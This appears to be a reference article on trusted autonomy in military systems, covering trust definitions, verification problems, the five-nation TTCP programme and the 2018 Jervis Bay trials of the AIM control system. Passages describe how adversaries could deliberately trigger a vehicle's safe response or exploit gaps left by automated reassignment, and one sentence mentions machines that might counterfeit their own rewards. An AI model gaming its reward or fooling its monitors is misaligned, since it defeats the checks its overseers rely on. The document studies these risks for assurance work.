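# Trusted autonomy: five-nation defence research and the verification of autonomous military systems

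## What trusted autonomy means and why it became a research field

Trusted autonomy is the study of when people may rely on machines that choose their own actions, and what evidence would justify doing so. It draws on robotics, artificial intelligence, the psychology of trust and test engineering. Armed forces have funded much of the work because they want machines that keep functioning in places nobody controls and when opponents interfere with them. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share part of this research through The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), an arrangement for pooling defence science. Much TTCP work is unpublished, so public accounts of the field rely largely on national documents and on academic work that defence agencies sponsor.

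### Automation and autonomy

An uncrewed vehicle that patrols the fence of an air base at night is automated if its designers have settled every response beforehand. It might drive a fixed route, stop when its sensors register an obstacle, and raise an alarm if a camera picks up movement. If the base commander instead gives the vehicle only the goal of watching the fence and reporting intruders, its software must decide which stretch to visit next, whether a noise deserves a detour, and how to get round a flooded track. The vehicle is then an autonomous system, a machine that selects actions towards a goal without step-by-step human commands.

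Uncertainty is what separates the need for autonomy from the need for automation. *DoD Priorities for Autonomy R&D* (2011), a set of US Department of Defense briefing slides, places the "sweet spot of automation" where both the situation and the proper reaction are known. The patrol vehicle is outside that spot when it detects a shape in the fog that it can't identify, and it may be outside it when protesters crowd the gate and the proper reaction is unclear. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) likewise hold that automation is enough where there is no uncertainty. Their edited volume, *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, gave the field much of its vocabulary. Its introduction builds up the idea of autonomy in steps instead of defining trusted autonomy in one sentence. It starts with an agent that acts in an environment and persists there despite hardship. Acting means using a capability to achieve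 an intent, given awareness, and the agent chooses the capability based on the gap between its awareness and its intent. For example, the patrol vehicle intends to keep the whole fence under watch, registers that it has not visited the north corner for forty minutes, and drives there.

Many real machines fall between the two vehicles. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find no clear division between automatic, automated and autonomous, and suggest looking at each function separately. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself but does not pick its target, while Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun performs only targeting autonomously, using motion detectors. Attempts to grade whole systems have had little success. The Defense Science Board, a group of independent advisers to the Pentagon, urged it in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012)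 to drop "levels of autonomy" altogether. *What will it take to trust autonomous systems*, in Australian Defence Magazine, points out that engineers build reliable safety-critical systems without specifying levels of reliability, and that what matters is how the system must behave on its missions. This seems right for anyone who has to approve the patrol vehicle, since a grade on a scale does not show whether it will stop for a child.

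### Trust and trustworthiness

In most of this literature, trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify relying on the system for a stated task and setting. A guard who lets an autonomous vehicle patrol a fence alone trusts it, but whether that trust is justified depends on factors such as how well its sensors work in fog. Guards may ignore alarms from a good vehicle or stop checking the cameras of a poor one. Researchers therefore aim for calibrated trust, which matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand.

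Some definitions do not separate trust from trustworthiness. Chance (2023) defines a trustworthiness quality as a non-functional property that promotes reliance on a system, or enables its adoption, with respect to the views of the people concerned. Read literally, this would include a soothing voice on the vehicle's loudspeaker if it made the guards more willing to rely on the vehicle.

A deeper disagreement concerns whether "trust" is the right word for reliance on a machine. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, argue that someone who relies on a machine with no concept of trust merely has confidence in its performance. When the machine fails, people call the manufacturer untrustworthy and not the machine. For these authors trust between people is a social contract, in which one party delegates a task and accepts a risk while the other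 promises, openly or tacitly, to deserve it. They also write it as a game. If the truster holds back, both sides get 0. If the truster delegates and the trustee keeps faith, the truster gains *G* and the trustee *Z*; if the trustee defects, the truster loses *R* and the trustee takes *W*. Because *W* exceeds *Z*, the trustee faces a temptation of *W* − *Z*. The patrol vehicle has no obvious payoff to put in either place. It can misread a shadow or throw a track, but nothing tempts it to betray the guard. (A vehicle that engineers trained to maximise a reward signal comes closer to having payoffs, and one chapter of the 2018 volume does examine machines that might counterfeit their own rewards.)

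Ordinary usage counts against this distinction. Abbass and colleagues themselves report a three-phase study by Jian and others in which people's perceptions of trust did not differ between human partners and machines. That result shows how people use the word, but it doesn't establish that the usage is apt. Defence planners have mostly followed ordinary usage. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, says calibrated trust requires an understanding of, and confidence in, the machine's behaviour and decisions across a range of conditions, which is close to what Abbass and colleagues would call confidence. They concede that other researchers may count such cases as forms of trust, and they offer their distinction only as a guiding principle.

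The 2015 paper makes autonomy a necessary condition of trust. Yet the 2018 volume includes a theorem by Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu which, as Abbass and colleagues summarise it, states that under certain formal assumptions an artificial agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy in the eyes of a fully informed rational observer. If one insists on the richer sense, then, a machine awkwardly becomes a fit object of trust at about the point where the grounds for trusting it weaken. The theorem may not apply to the patrol vehicle, since it is far from clear that choosing a detour round a flooded track counts as creativity in the relevant sense. The thinner sense is enough for approving equipment, because it directs attention to evidence of performance and leaves responsibility with the makers and commanders who can answer for a failure.

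### Verification, validation and the legal weapons review

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specified system does what its users need in its real setting. Suppose the specification requires the patrol vehicle to halt at least two metres from any person. Engineers drive it at mannequins a few hundred times and it halts every time, which is good evidence that it meets the requirement. In the first exercise at the base, one intruder holds the vehicle in place by standing in front of it while two others cut the fence. The specification was wrong, even though the vehicle met it, because it allowed anyone to immobilise the vehicle this way.

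Verification requires a specification, and Chance treats writing one as a separate, earlier step. That step is hard for autonomous systems. In *Assured Autonomy*, which draws together a series of US workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) call the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck. Requirements can also conflict. Their example is determinism, which means always taking the same action in the same state. It helps engineers trace the cause of a failure, but some circumstances call for calculated risks instead. The same conflict arises on the air base, where a vehicle that moves predictably is easier to check but also easier to avoid.

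If the commander wants to arm the vehicle, it also needs a legal weapons review, which is a state's check that it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. The review is separate from acceptance testing, since a perfectly reliable weapon can still be unlawful, but the two depend on each other. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, so if the armed vehicle selects its own targets, the reviewers need evidence of how well it tells a raider from a farm worker.

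### Why ordinary acceptance testing falls short

In ordinary acceptance testing, the buyer writes requirements, runs the product under chosen conditions and accepts it if it meets them. This works well for a truck because engineers understand the physics. A truck that brakes properly at 40 and 60 kilometres an hour will also brake properly at 50.

The patrol vehicle can meet far more situations than anyone can test. Bornstein lists "state-space explosion" among the hard problems of testing autonomy, meaning that the space of possible decisions is too complex to search or test exhaustively. If a patrol is described by twelve conditions, such as light, rain, road surface and the number of people nearby, each with five settings, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. At ten minutes a run, a single vehicle would need more than 4,600 years to test each combination once, and one run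 per combination would still be far too few to show a low failure rate.

Testers therefore try only a sample of conditions and rely on similar conditions producing similar results. *So, where are all the robots?* (2016), by Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid of DST Group, Australia's defence science agency, describes a case where a change in weather produced very different results. At a driverless-car contest that Hyundai held in South Korea in October 2014, everything worked on the first day, but it rained on the second. In one eight-minute run, observers reported seven kinds of catastrophic failure, including driving over kerbs and running stop lights, apparently because reflections from the wet road caused perception errors. A human operator had to get in and reverse the car back onto the road. This is a single anecdote, and driverless cars have improved a lot since then.

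Learned components add a different difficulty. The patrol vehicle's camera software learns from example images what a person looks like. No engineer has completely described a person in terms of pixels, so testers have no full specification to check the software against, only more examples. Topcu and colleagues add that such components may learn unsafe behaviour, or become so complex that formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, have had limited effect on them.

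Suppose the developers then retrain the vehicle on pictures of wet roads. Retraining can change its behaviour on dry roads too, so they can no longer rely on last month's test results. Even if the software stays the same, the old evidence may not apply if the air force moves the vehicle to a harbour. This is what Topcu and colleagues mean when they write that assurance, the justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, is "context-dependent and not once and for all".

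Military autonomous systems differ from civil ones because they face an adversary. A failure rate measured on a test range predicts performance in service only if conditions in service resemble those on the range, and an adversary has good reason to make them different. An intruder who watches a patrol vehicle for a week may notice that it loses sight of people against the low sun, and attack at dawn. A fault that turned up once in ten thousand test runs may then turn up in every attack. Civil robotics largely avoids this problem by controlling the surroundings, which a base under attack cannot do. In the foreword to the programme report by Scholz, Bolia and colleagues (2017), in *Program Tyche Biennial Report 2015/16 & 2016/17*, Australia's then Chief Defence Scientist, Alex Zelinsky, gave the examples of container handling at Port Botany and Rio Tinto's mines, where operators keep people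 out of the working area and, when something goes wrong, shut the machines down and send in a repair team.

### How the field formed

The phrase "trusted autonomy" came from computer science. Abbass and colleagues trace it to Huhns and Buell, who used it in 2002 for software agents on the internet and equated it with trustworthy systems. Military funding followed about a decade later. Lemnios, then the Pentagon's research chief, testified that in fiscal year 2010 the Department of Defense gathered more than 200 scientists, engineers, operators and other specialists to work out which technologies its missions would need. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates issued the resulting memorandum on 19 April 2011. It named seven science and technology priorities, including autonomy, cyber and electronic warfare. Inside Defense reported that the memorandum required a roadmap for each.

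The Department of Defense's *S&T Emphasis Areas* describes the new priority only as "Autonomous systems to augment military operations", and does not mention trust or testing. In 2012, a Defense Science Board task force addressed much of what was missing. It asked the Pentagon to design autonomous systems around collaboration between people and machines, and to create test techniques for the particular problems of autonomy.

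The Autonomy Community of Interest, through which the armed services and defence agencies coordinated their research, turned this into a programme. Bornstein, the community's lead, presented its roadmap in March 2015. The Pentagon's 2015 budget request included $149 million for science and technology work on autonomy. The community divided the work into four challenge areas.

| Challenge area | What researchers were to achieve | What it would mean for the patrol vehicle |
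|---|---|---|
| Machine perception, reasoning and intelligence | Machines that understand a situation well enough to need far less human intervention | It tells a person from a shadow and picks a sensible response |
| Human/autonomous system interaction and collaboration | Calibrated trust, shared understanding and smooth handovers of control | The guard can see why it left its usual route |
| Scalable teaming of autonomous systems | Mixed groups that divide tasks among themselves and tolerate losses | Five vehicles redivide the fence when a sixth breaks down |
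| Test, evaluation, validation and verification | Methods for producing evidence from first requirements through to operation | The commander has grounds for letting it out of the gate |

The fourth area covered most of the difficulties described above. Its goals included tools for writing testable requirements, real-time monitoring to catch bad decisions, and reusable assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptable for a stated use. One small study took a different approach and examined whether the Pentagon could license a machine task by task, comparing the "pedigree" of a learning algorithm with the competence of a human operator. Bornstein noted that there were no plans to pursue the idea after the study. His list of enduring gaps still included the lack of any way to assess the safety of systems that learn and change their behaviour over time.

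Scholz and Reid argued in 2016 that defence automation had reached diminishing returns, that nobody had yet fielded an autonomous system "worthy of the name", and that adding complexity to automated machines would make them less trustworthy and harder to verify. They were making the case for their own research programme, Tyche, named after the Greek goddess of fortune, which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group) had funded since July 2015. According to DST Group's *ISTAS 2016 Welcome Address* (2016), the programme aimed to put Australia in the world's top five in the science of trusted autonomous systems within seven years. By "trusted autonomous system" DST Group meant the machine, the human and their integration together, so that the strengths of one part could cover the weaknesses of another.

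Scholz and colleagues group Tyche's projects under human-machine integration, high-level autonomy, machine-machine interaction and embodied autonomy, which covers vehicles and sensors. One project resembled the patrol vehicle in the example. DST Group worked with the software firm AOS Group to build an "Intelligent Watch Dog" for perimeter security, in which several machines respond under a supervising human. Another project, with Macquarie University, gave volunteers civilian versions of the trolley problem that required weighing lives lost against lives saved. The researchers hoped to learn how people judge proportionality, the legal limit on civilian harm in an attack. They found no uniform pattern of reasoning, and recommended that designers build an algorithm on legally defensible variables and then test whether military personnel trusted it. Such a test would not show whether the algorithm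 deserved that trust.

Unlike the American programme, Tyche had no theme for testing and verification. Scholz and colleagues mention certification as a task for its successor, a research centre that would join defence, industry and universities. iTnews' *Defence is building a system to control autonomous fleets* (2017) reported that the government would contribute A$8 million a year to the centre, capped at A$50 million over seven years.

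The 2018 volume came out of the same effort. DST Group paid to make it free to read, and two of its three editors, Scholz and Reid, worked there. The third, Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales, had led the 2015 paper. The book's three parts cover autonomy, trust and the two combined, and Abbass and colleagues recruited psychologists, philosophers and serving defence officials as well as computer scientists. Some of the contributors had met at DST Group's first invitational symposium, though the book's foreword dates that meeting to July 2015 and the Tyche report dates it to May 2016. Progress from this foundational work to fielded systems has been slow. The Australian National University's *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains* (2024) reports that the university and the defence science agency were holding a first workshop in June 2024 on how to turn theory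 into practice.

The American and Australian efforts were connected early on. In May 2016 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research signed an agreement with DST Group to exchange information and jointly fund basic research on autonomous systems and human-machine teaming. By then, Tyche's human-autonomy teaming researchers were also helping to design and evaluate the Autonomy Strategic Challenge, a larger joint project that all five countries ran through TTCP.

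## How the five-nation programme organises shared research

The Autonomy Strategic Challenge was a late addition to a programme that dates from 25 October 1957, when President Dwight Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan declared national self-sufficiency out of date and agreed that their countries would pool resources and divide tasks. Canada joined immediately afterwards. Australia joined in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969, according to the programme's rulebook, TTCP 201 (The Technical Cooperation Program, 2009). The programme covers only conventional defence research, and a separate committee dealt with atomic matters.

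By 1971 the original eight groups of specialists had become 17, with 57 panels and 43 working groups under them. The members were convinced that the programme had grown too large and that some of its work was of marginal value, so they reviewed it late that year and narrowed its scope in 1972. In 1994 the United States concluded that it needed a formal memorandum of understanding for every defence arrangement of this kind. The five countries' defence establishments signed one in Melbourne in October 1995, which gave the programme a firmer legal basis.

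### Who decides and who does the work

Five officials, whom TTCP calls Principals, govern the programme. Each is a senior figure in a national defence science organisation, such as Australia's Chief Defence Scientist. They meet once a year, have no permanent head, and must make almost all their joint decisions unanimously.

Below them, groups plan the research. In 2009 there were eleven, including Land Systems, Sensors, and Human Resources and Performance. None was dedicated to autonomy or artificial intelligence, though the list may have changed since. Work on the patrol vehicle from the previous section would have been split among at least three groups, one for the vehicle, one for its cameras and one for the guard who supervises it. Most groups run six to ten smaller bodies. Technical panels are standing teams that work on a subject for years, while action groups form to solve one problem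 and then disband. Scientists and engineers in the national laboratories do most of the research and share it through these bodies.

A subject that cuts across so many groups needs a different arrangement, and the 2009 rules already allowed for "pan-TTCP initiatives". The strategic challenges seem to have developed from that idea. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) describes them as three-year efforts on specific technical areas, which the Principals agree on and direct. One on cyber security began in 2014.

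### Who pays

Most TTCP work is what the programme calls harmonisation and alignment. A group compares the five national research programmes, picks a problem that several of them share, and either divides up the work or brings everyone's equipment to one country's test range. Each country pays for its own part and accepts the risk to its own people and equipment. Members commit to best efforts, so a country can withdraw without breaking an agreement. In the United States, a Department of Defense instruction (DoD, 2012) requires the heads of the department's component organisations to budget for the costs of taking part.

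Countries sign a Project Arrangement, which binds them under international law, when money will pass between them or when one partner's withdrawal would wreck the work. Negotiating one typically takes 9 to 18 months, a long time in a field where software changes every few weeks. This may help explain why most collaboration stays informal.

Members must also exchange information of roughly equal value, but the balance applies to TTCP as a whole and over a reasonable period. A small country can therefore offer a test range or a strong team in one field and draw on American research in another. This matters because the United States spends many times what its partners spend on military research. Garamone noted this gap in *Program encourages scientific collaborations*, when the programme reached its fiftieth year. He reported that Andre van Tilborg, then the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary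 for science and technology, thought the United States still benefited from the programme. Van Tilborg's examples included software that took five years to develop and estimates a strike's collateral damage before anyone fires. He said no partner would have developed such tools alone, and certainly not as quickly. However, he held the post that TTCP's rules list as the American Principal, and the article does not compare the programme with purely national projects.

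### One piece of software, from laboratory to joint trial

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) took a command-and-control system called MAPLE (Maritime Autonomous Platform Exploitation) to Autonomous Warrior 18, the 2018 exercise in Australia that hosted trials for the Autonomy Strategic Challenge. At the time, most uncrewed vehicles needed at least one operator each at a purpose-built control station, whereas MAPLE coordinates squads of vehicles. Dstl built it as a set of applications that run on a version of the Royal Navy's combat management system and feed data from the vehicles into a ship's tactical display.

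TTCP's rules treat software like any other information, and what the partners may do with it depends on who produced it and when. Dstl did not explain in its announcement of the trial how it classified MAPLE, but the rules would sort the material roughly as follows.

| Category | What it would cover here | What the countries taking part may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Background information, produced outside the joint activity | MAPLE as Dstl brought it to Australia | Use it to carry out the activity, and use the results for defence purposes |
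| National foreground information, which one country produces during the activity | Changes that Dstl's programmers made on their own for the trial | Use it for defence purposes |
| Jointly generated foreground information | Test data that a mixed team recorded and analysed together | Use it for defence purposes, and pass it on only if every contributing country agrees |

If Dstl had sent its partners a description of MAPLE outside any joint activity, they could have used it only for information and evaluation. A partner may never turn another's information into a product and sell it to an outside country without written permission.

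A laboratory can take part in a trial without sharing all the technology it uses there. Partners can watch MAPLE direct a squad of boats, for example, without receiving its code. Handing over a software package may require a formal transfer agreement, which takes three to six months if the United States is involved. Reports containing background information normally go to all five members, but only if this respects companies' proprietary rights and the owner's national disclosure policy. It is not clear from Dstl's account how much of MAPLE the other four countries received.

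Each country receives results through its representative on the group, who circulates reports to the people who need them and sends copies to a national archive. Members can routinely exchange material classified up to Secret, and up to Top Secret if the supplying country agrees. Britain then decides for itself whether the Royal Navy adopts MAPLE.

### The cyber and AI challenges

The 2014 cyber challenge dealt directly with trustworthiness. According to Stanley-Lockman, its researchers worked on assessing vulnerabilities, red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points), combining components that deserve different levels of trust, and measuring trustworthiness. They settled on thirteen attributes, including reliability, safety, robustness and "leanness". These are properties of the system, not attitudes of its users, whereas some later definitions mix the two. Jin-Hee Cho,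 Patrick Hurley and Shouhuai Xu published the framework at an open conference in 2016.

The AI Strategic Challenge followed the autonomy one. Its exact start date is unclear, but Robert Bolia presented it at an American naval workshop in February 2020. It had a working group on law and ethics, and one of its themes was trust and transparency. Researchers wanted to learn how much a machine should reveal about its workings, how this affects the joint performance of people and machine, and what level of transparency would increase trust in the intended use. That use was often the transfer of tactical control between units, services or nations. For example, a Canadian operator might take over an Australian patrol vehicle halfway through a shift without ever having seen how it behaves. Transparency would help if it showed the operator the vehicle's weaknesses, but it could do harm if it only made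 the operator more comfortable.

More than 150 defence scientists from the five countries took part in field trials in 2023 at HMAS Creswell, a naval base at Jervis Bay in Australia, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *AI technology rises to the challenge* (2024). The experiments had five streams, including detecting and identifying objects with computers close to the front line, sharing resources across the battlespace, helping soldiers on foot understand their surroundings, and adversarial AI. Chris Shanahan, who directed the experiments, said the aim was to "put AI solutions under stress" in realistic conditions and find their strengths and weaknesses. The article does not list any weaknesses. If the challenge was already running in early 2020, it seems to have lasted longer than the usual three years.

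Even less is public about the law and ethics group. Stanley-Lockman could establish little except that the lead author of Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* was a member.

### The memorandum on testing and verification

Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) gave a more detailed public account of the testing problem in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, a memorandum summarising research for a US/UK technical exchange on AI and autonomy. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which carries out studies for the Pentagon, and their views were not official policy. Nothing in the memorandum connects it to TTCP.

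Members often work together in smaller groups like this. AI Magazine's *UK and US research labs conduct military AI demonstrations* describes a five-year agreement between Dstl and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The agreement's name closely resembles that of the 2018 meeting, though this may be a coincidence. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a joint programme on AI and cyber security with the British and Canadian defence ministries. TTCP remains in use alongside such agreements. The Government of Canada's *Line of Effort 5*, part of its defence AI strategy, names TTCP, the Five Eyes and NATO as channels for cooperation with allies.

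Haugh and colleagues list ten challenges, which they took from Pentagon training materials then in preparation. The previous section covered several of these, such as behaviour that changes after fielding. Another is finding out why a machine went wrong. Suppose the patrol vehicle drives past an intruder. It may have mistaken the person for a bush, recognised a person but wrongly concluded that he belonged there, or correctly identified an intruder but chosen to inspect a gate instead. These failures look identical from the outside but need different repairs, so testers have to measure the software's internal states. The memorandum calls this cognitive instrumentation. Testers still need it when a machine reports its own reasons, because someone has to check that the reports are true.

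The paper reports that academic work relevant to defence was concentrated in formal methods, which can prove, for example, that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is turning. But such proofs work only for software of limited size, cannot cover every property that matters, and may become invalid after any change to the system. How to combine them with ordinary trials remained an open question.

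In adversarial testing, software searches for the conditions most likely to make a system fail, so testers may not have to try all 244 million combinations. They still need someone who knows the mission well enough to judge how likely those conditions are. The memorandum gives the example of a fault that appears only in heavy rain below −40°C, which does not need fixing because those conditions would not occur together.

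Monitoring the system in operation also had gaps. It is much easier to detect that a vehicle is about to hit a wall than that it has misinterpreted a scene. The monitor also needs verifying, and an opponent may learn to trigger the safe response on purpose, as the intruder in the earlier example did by standing in front of the vehicle to immobilise it.

Research on training data had barely begun. One image-analysis system had learned to tell American from Russian equipment by how brightly lit the pictures were. The paper listed labelling, reuse, synthetic data and security among the unresolved issues, and said researchers had probably not yet identified all the important ones.

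Perhaps the most serious gap for armed forces was in research on uses where a single error could be catastrophic. AI had done best where errors did little harm, and the authors knew of few research programmes on these higher-risk uses apart from driverless cars. They expected that successful fielding would often mean giving up some capability in return for fewer disasters and behaviour that people can understand. Testers can inform that trade-off, but a government has to decide how much risk to accept.

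### What TTCP cannot decide

TTCP has no power to approve weapons for its members. The rulebook does not state this explicitly, but it gives no TTCP body that authority, and TTCP's scope ends before the development of specific weapon systems. Each state remains responsible for its own legal weapons review. Even the safety of a joint trial depends on a national judgement, because the trial's leader must reduce the risks to a level the host country accepts.

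Groups in The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) may establish common methods and standards for testing, so the five countries could agree on how to measure a patrol vehicle's rate of missed intruders. The rules don't oblige a member to use that measure when it buys a vehicle. The armed services have separate bodies for making their equipment work together, and TTCP's groups may exchange information and run joint activities with those bodies. A Project Arrangement binds its signatories only to the work and money they have promised.

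Outsiders have trouble judging how well any of this works. TTCP can release a report without restriction only if every contributing country agrees, so a single refusal keeps it restricted. A country may have good reason to refuse, since a report that the vehicle's cameras fail against the low sun would be as useful to an intruder as to an engineer. But the same rule hides trials whether they went well, went badly or taught nobody anything, and the published accounts come mostly from the organisations that ran the trials. The 2023 trials may have exposed serious faults that engineers have since corrected, or they may have been mainly a demonstration, and the published account does not settle which. Internal scrutiny exists, but each group's chair helps to grade the group's performance in a yearly health report to the Principals. One criticism did reach the public. The belief behind the 1971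 review, that the programme had grown too large, appears in a rulebook issued 38 years later.

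## The Autonomy Strategic Challenge and the 2018 Jervis Bay trials

The Autonomy Strategic Challenge is one of the few TTCP efforts whose organisers have published performance figures. It aimed to improve, demonstrate and evaluate the military usefulness of autonomous systems in littoral (coastal) operations. The five countries built a shared control system called Allied IMPACT (AIM) to put one person in charge of many different vehicles, and tested it at Jervis Bay in November 2018. Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019) presented the results in *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* at a symposium on defence human sciences.

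### From IMPACT to Allied IMPACT

AIM grew out of IMPACT, a control station that the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed with the other American services. (This is not the IMPACTS model of trust, which the next section covers.) Operators of IMPACT give their orders as "plays", a term from team sports, where a coach names a play and the players already know their parts. An operator who wants a suspicious boat inspected calls an inspection play and points to the boat. The software then picks a vehicle, plans its route and, if there are several options, recommends one. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that one operator could manage a dozen simulated vehicles on base-defence tasks this way. Testers can also work through a fixed list of plays, although the same play can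 unfold quite differently depending on which vehicles are free.

AIM extended the idea to real vehicles and to software from all five countries. By the time of the trials, 14 organisations had developed 22 components for it. The components exchange messages through a central hub, so each needs only one link. If every component had to connect directly to every other, engineers could have as many as 231 links to build and maintain.

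One component's errors can still reach the others through the hub. Nowina-Krowicki, Argent and colleagues (2018), in *Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative*, warn that changing a single piece of information can alter the picture on the operator's screen, the restrictions on the vehicles and the options that AIM offers. Operators struggle to track these effects or work out their causes. Much of what the partners added to IMPACT addresses this problem.

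### Advice, explanations and monitoring

AIM's recommender combines the available intelligence with its own simulations of how an intruder might behave, then suggests the areas where a search for a threat is most likely to succeed. Pongracic and colleagues name three techniques it uses but don't explain how they fit together.

One is Bayesian learning, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose intelligence gives a 30 per cent chance that a smuggler's boat is in the northern part of a bay, and a drone would spot it there four times out of five. If the drone searches that part and finds nothing, the chance that the boat is there falls to (0.3 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.3 × 0.8), or about 8 per cent, and the chance for every other area rises by nearly a third.

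Simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms search for good plans when there are too many to compare one by one. Simulated annealing changes a plan at random and keeps every improvement. It also keeps a change for the worse with probability *e*^(−Δ/*T*), where Δ is the loss and *T* is a "temperature" that the software gradually lowers. Accepting worse plans early on prevents the search from settling on the first decent one it finds, and by the end it accepts almost only improvements. Evolutionary algorithms keep many plans at once, combine and alter the best, and discard the rest.

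The recommender's usefulness depends on how realistic the simulated intruders are. If they always stay close to shore, a real smuggler who crosses the middle of the bay may get through. The published results do not show how often the recommender pointed to the right area.

When AIM does something unexpected, the operator can ask why. A component called Narrative answers through a talking avatar, shown next to a map and a panel suited to the question. Narrative also briefs operators before a mission, reports on the condition of vehicles and explains plans. It explains past events using a running record. A program monitors the traffic at the hub and logs it in a standard format as entities (such as a position report), activities (such as sending out a drone) and agents (the vehicles or programs responsible). To explain an activity, Narrative follows the links back from it and arranges what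 it finds as a tree, in which every element has a stated relation to another. It can then leave out background the operator already knows and still give a connected account.

Narrative partly avoids the problem that Haugh and colleagues had raised about machines that report their own reasons, because it draws on messages that the programs exchanged. But it can't check whether those messages were right. If a camera program mistakes an ordinary fishing boat for a smuggler's, Narrative will correctly trace the pursuit back to that identification, and the operator still has to notice the mistake. Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues suggest that the avatar's behaviour and apparent emotions could convey risk and uncertainty and help to manage trust. A worried face might usefully warn the operator that a report is unreliable, but a confident one could make mistakes harder to notice by increasing the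 operator's trust in a report that is no more reliable.

Other components monitor plans that are already under way. Dstl supplied COMPACT, a policy tool that it describes as a way to operate autonomous systems safely in areas shared with crewed ones. A separate plan monitor detects developing problems in a plan and requests a remedy. Canada contributed an aid for weapon engagements, which the next section discusses. DARRT, an Australian tool, shows each vehicle's status, calculates performance measures during a mission and replays events afterwards for the team to review.

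### One intruder event

Descriptions of AIM's components and a worked example from Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues suggest that an intruder event would run roughly as follows. Intelligence suggests that a boat carrying arms will enter the bay. The recommender marks an area to watch, and the operator calls a play that sends a drone there. The drone's camera detects a boat and AIM alerts the operator, who looks at the images, finds the boat suspicious and calls another play to shadow it. The software assigns the task to the same drone and plots its course.

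The boat heads out to sea and the drone follows, coming close to losing radio contact. A policy checker predicts that the drone will break the rule on communications range and raises an alert. The plan monitor requests another vehicle to relay the drone's signals so that the pursuit can continue. The task manager calls the relay play by itself, and AIM takes a second vehicle off a routine background job and sends it into position.

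The operator did not order the second vehicle to leave, so he asks for an explanation when he sees it go. Narrative traces the relay back to the plan monitor's request, the range alert and the movement of the boat. The commander may also ask where the boat is going, and the operator has to answer while deciding what to do about it. DARRT keeps the data for the review afterwards.

AIM's choice in this example is reasonable, but if the background job was to watch a stretch of shoreline, nobody is watching it now. Two smugglers who understood the system could send one boat out to sea as a decoy and land the cargo from the other. An operator supervising a dozen or more other vehicles may not notice the gap in time, and an explanation given only on request won't help if the operator doesn't think to ask.

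### From Scotland to Jervis Bay

The challenge built on Unmanned Warrior, an exercise the Royal Navy held off north-west Scotland in 2016. Dstl's *MAST goes into action at Unmanned Warrior* reports that more than 40 autonomous systems took part. One was MAST, a fast uncrewed boat that Dstl later took to Australia. TTCP's mine warfare panel used the exercise for the last in a series of trials called Hell Bay. The US Office of Naval Research's *The Technical Cooperation Panel Hell Bay IV Trial* lists two underwater vehicles, two surface vessels and one aircraft in its plans. One aim was to make different countries' vehicles work together through common middleware, software that passes data between programs. Marine Technology News' *SeeByte Supports Unmanned Warrior Operators* (2016) reported that SeeByte, a firm that supported the American, Canadian and British laboratories, considered this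 a success.

Much of the autonomy demonstrated in Scotland was modest. The Royal Navy (2016) called most of the underwater vehicles "truly autonomous" because their crews programmed them with a mission, launched them and left them alone, sometimes for eight hours. These vehicles were closer to the patrol vehicle that drives a fixed route than to the one that decides where to go. A drone relayed signals between the search area and a control room in a shipping container. Two years later, AIM was meant to arrange such a relay without an order from the operator.

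Between the two exercises, the partners met in Britain in 2016, in Dayton and Portsmouth in 2017, and in Sydney in 2018 to combine their software and test it in simulation. Smith and Biggs, in *Securing interoperable and integrated command and control of unmanned systems*, call these events "Wizards", and the live trial at the end became the "Wizard of Aus". Australian Defence Magazine printed this as "Wizard of Oz", which in robotics means an experiment where a hidden person does the machine's job, but none of the accounts suggests that this happened at Jervis Bay.

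Autonomous Warrior 2018 ran from 5 to 23 November at HMAS Creswell and nearby. In DST's *The future of unmanned operations demonstrated at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2018), the Australian government promoted it as the largest activity of its kind ever held by Western allies. Australian Defence Magazine counted 450 participants from 42 organisations and 38 vehicles on display: 13 air, eight land, 14 sea-surface and three underwater. These figures cover the whole exercise, of which the AIM evaluation was only one part. Companies exhibited their products, the Australian navy and army exercised machines already in service, and some DST scientists practised minehunting and anti-submarine missions with the navy and several firms, as DST's *High-fives for autonomy on the high seas* describes. The AIM team had more than 100 scientists from eight research laboratories.

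In the smuggling scenario, a suspect fishing boat entered the bay and its crew threw weapons overboard during the chase. Underwater vehicles then had to find the weapons on the seabed and identify them down to their serial numbers.

### The evaluation and its results

The team carried out six live trials covering smuggling, the protection of a military unit and an attack on a base. An experienced AIM operator ran the system, while seven subject-matter experts from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States watched, commented and rated it. The experts then operated the system themselves in seven simulated trials, presumably one each. Each simulated trial lasted an hour and combined elements of all the scenarios into four types of event and 35 tasks, an average of one task every 103 seconds.

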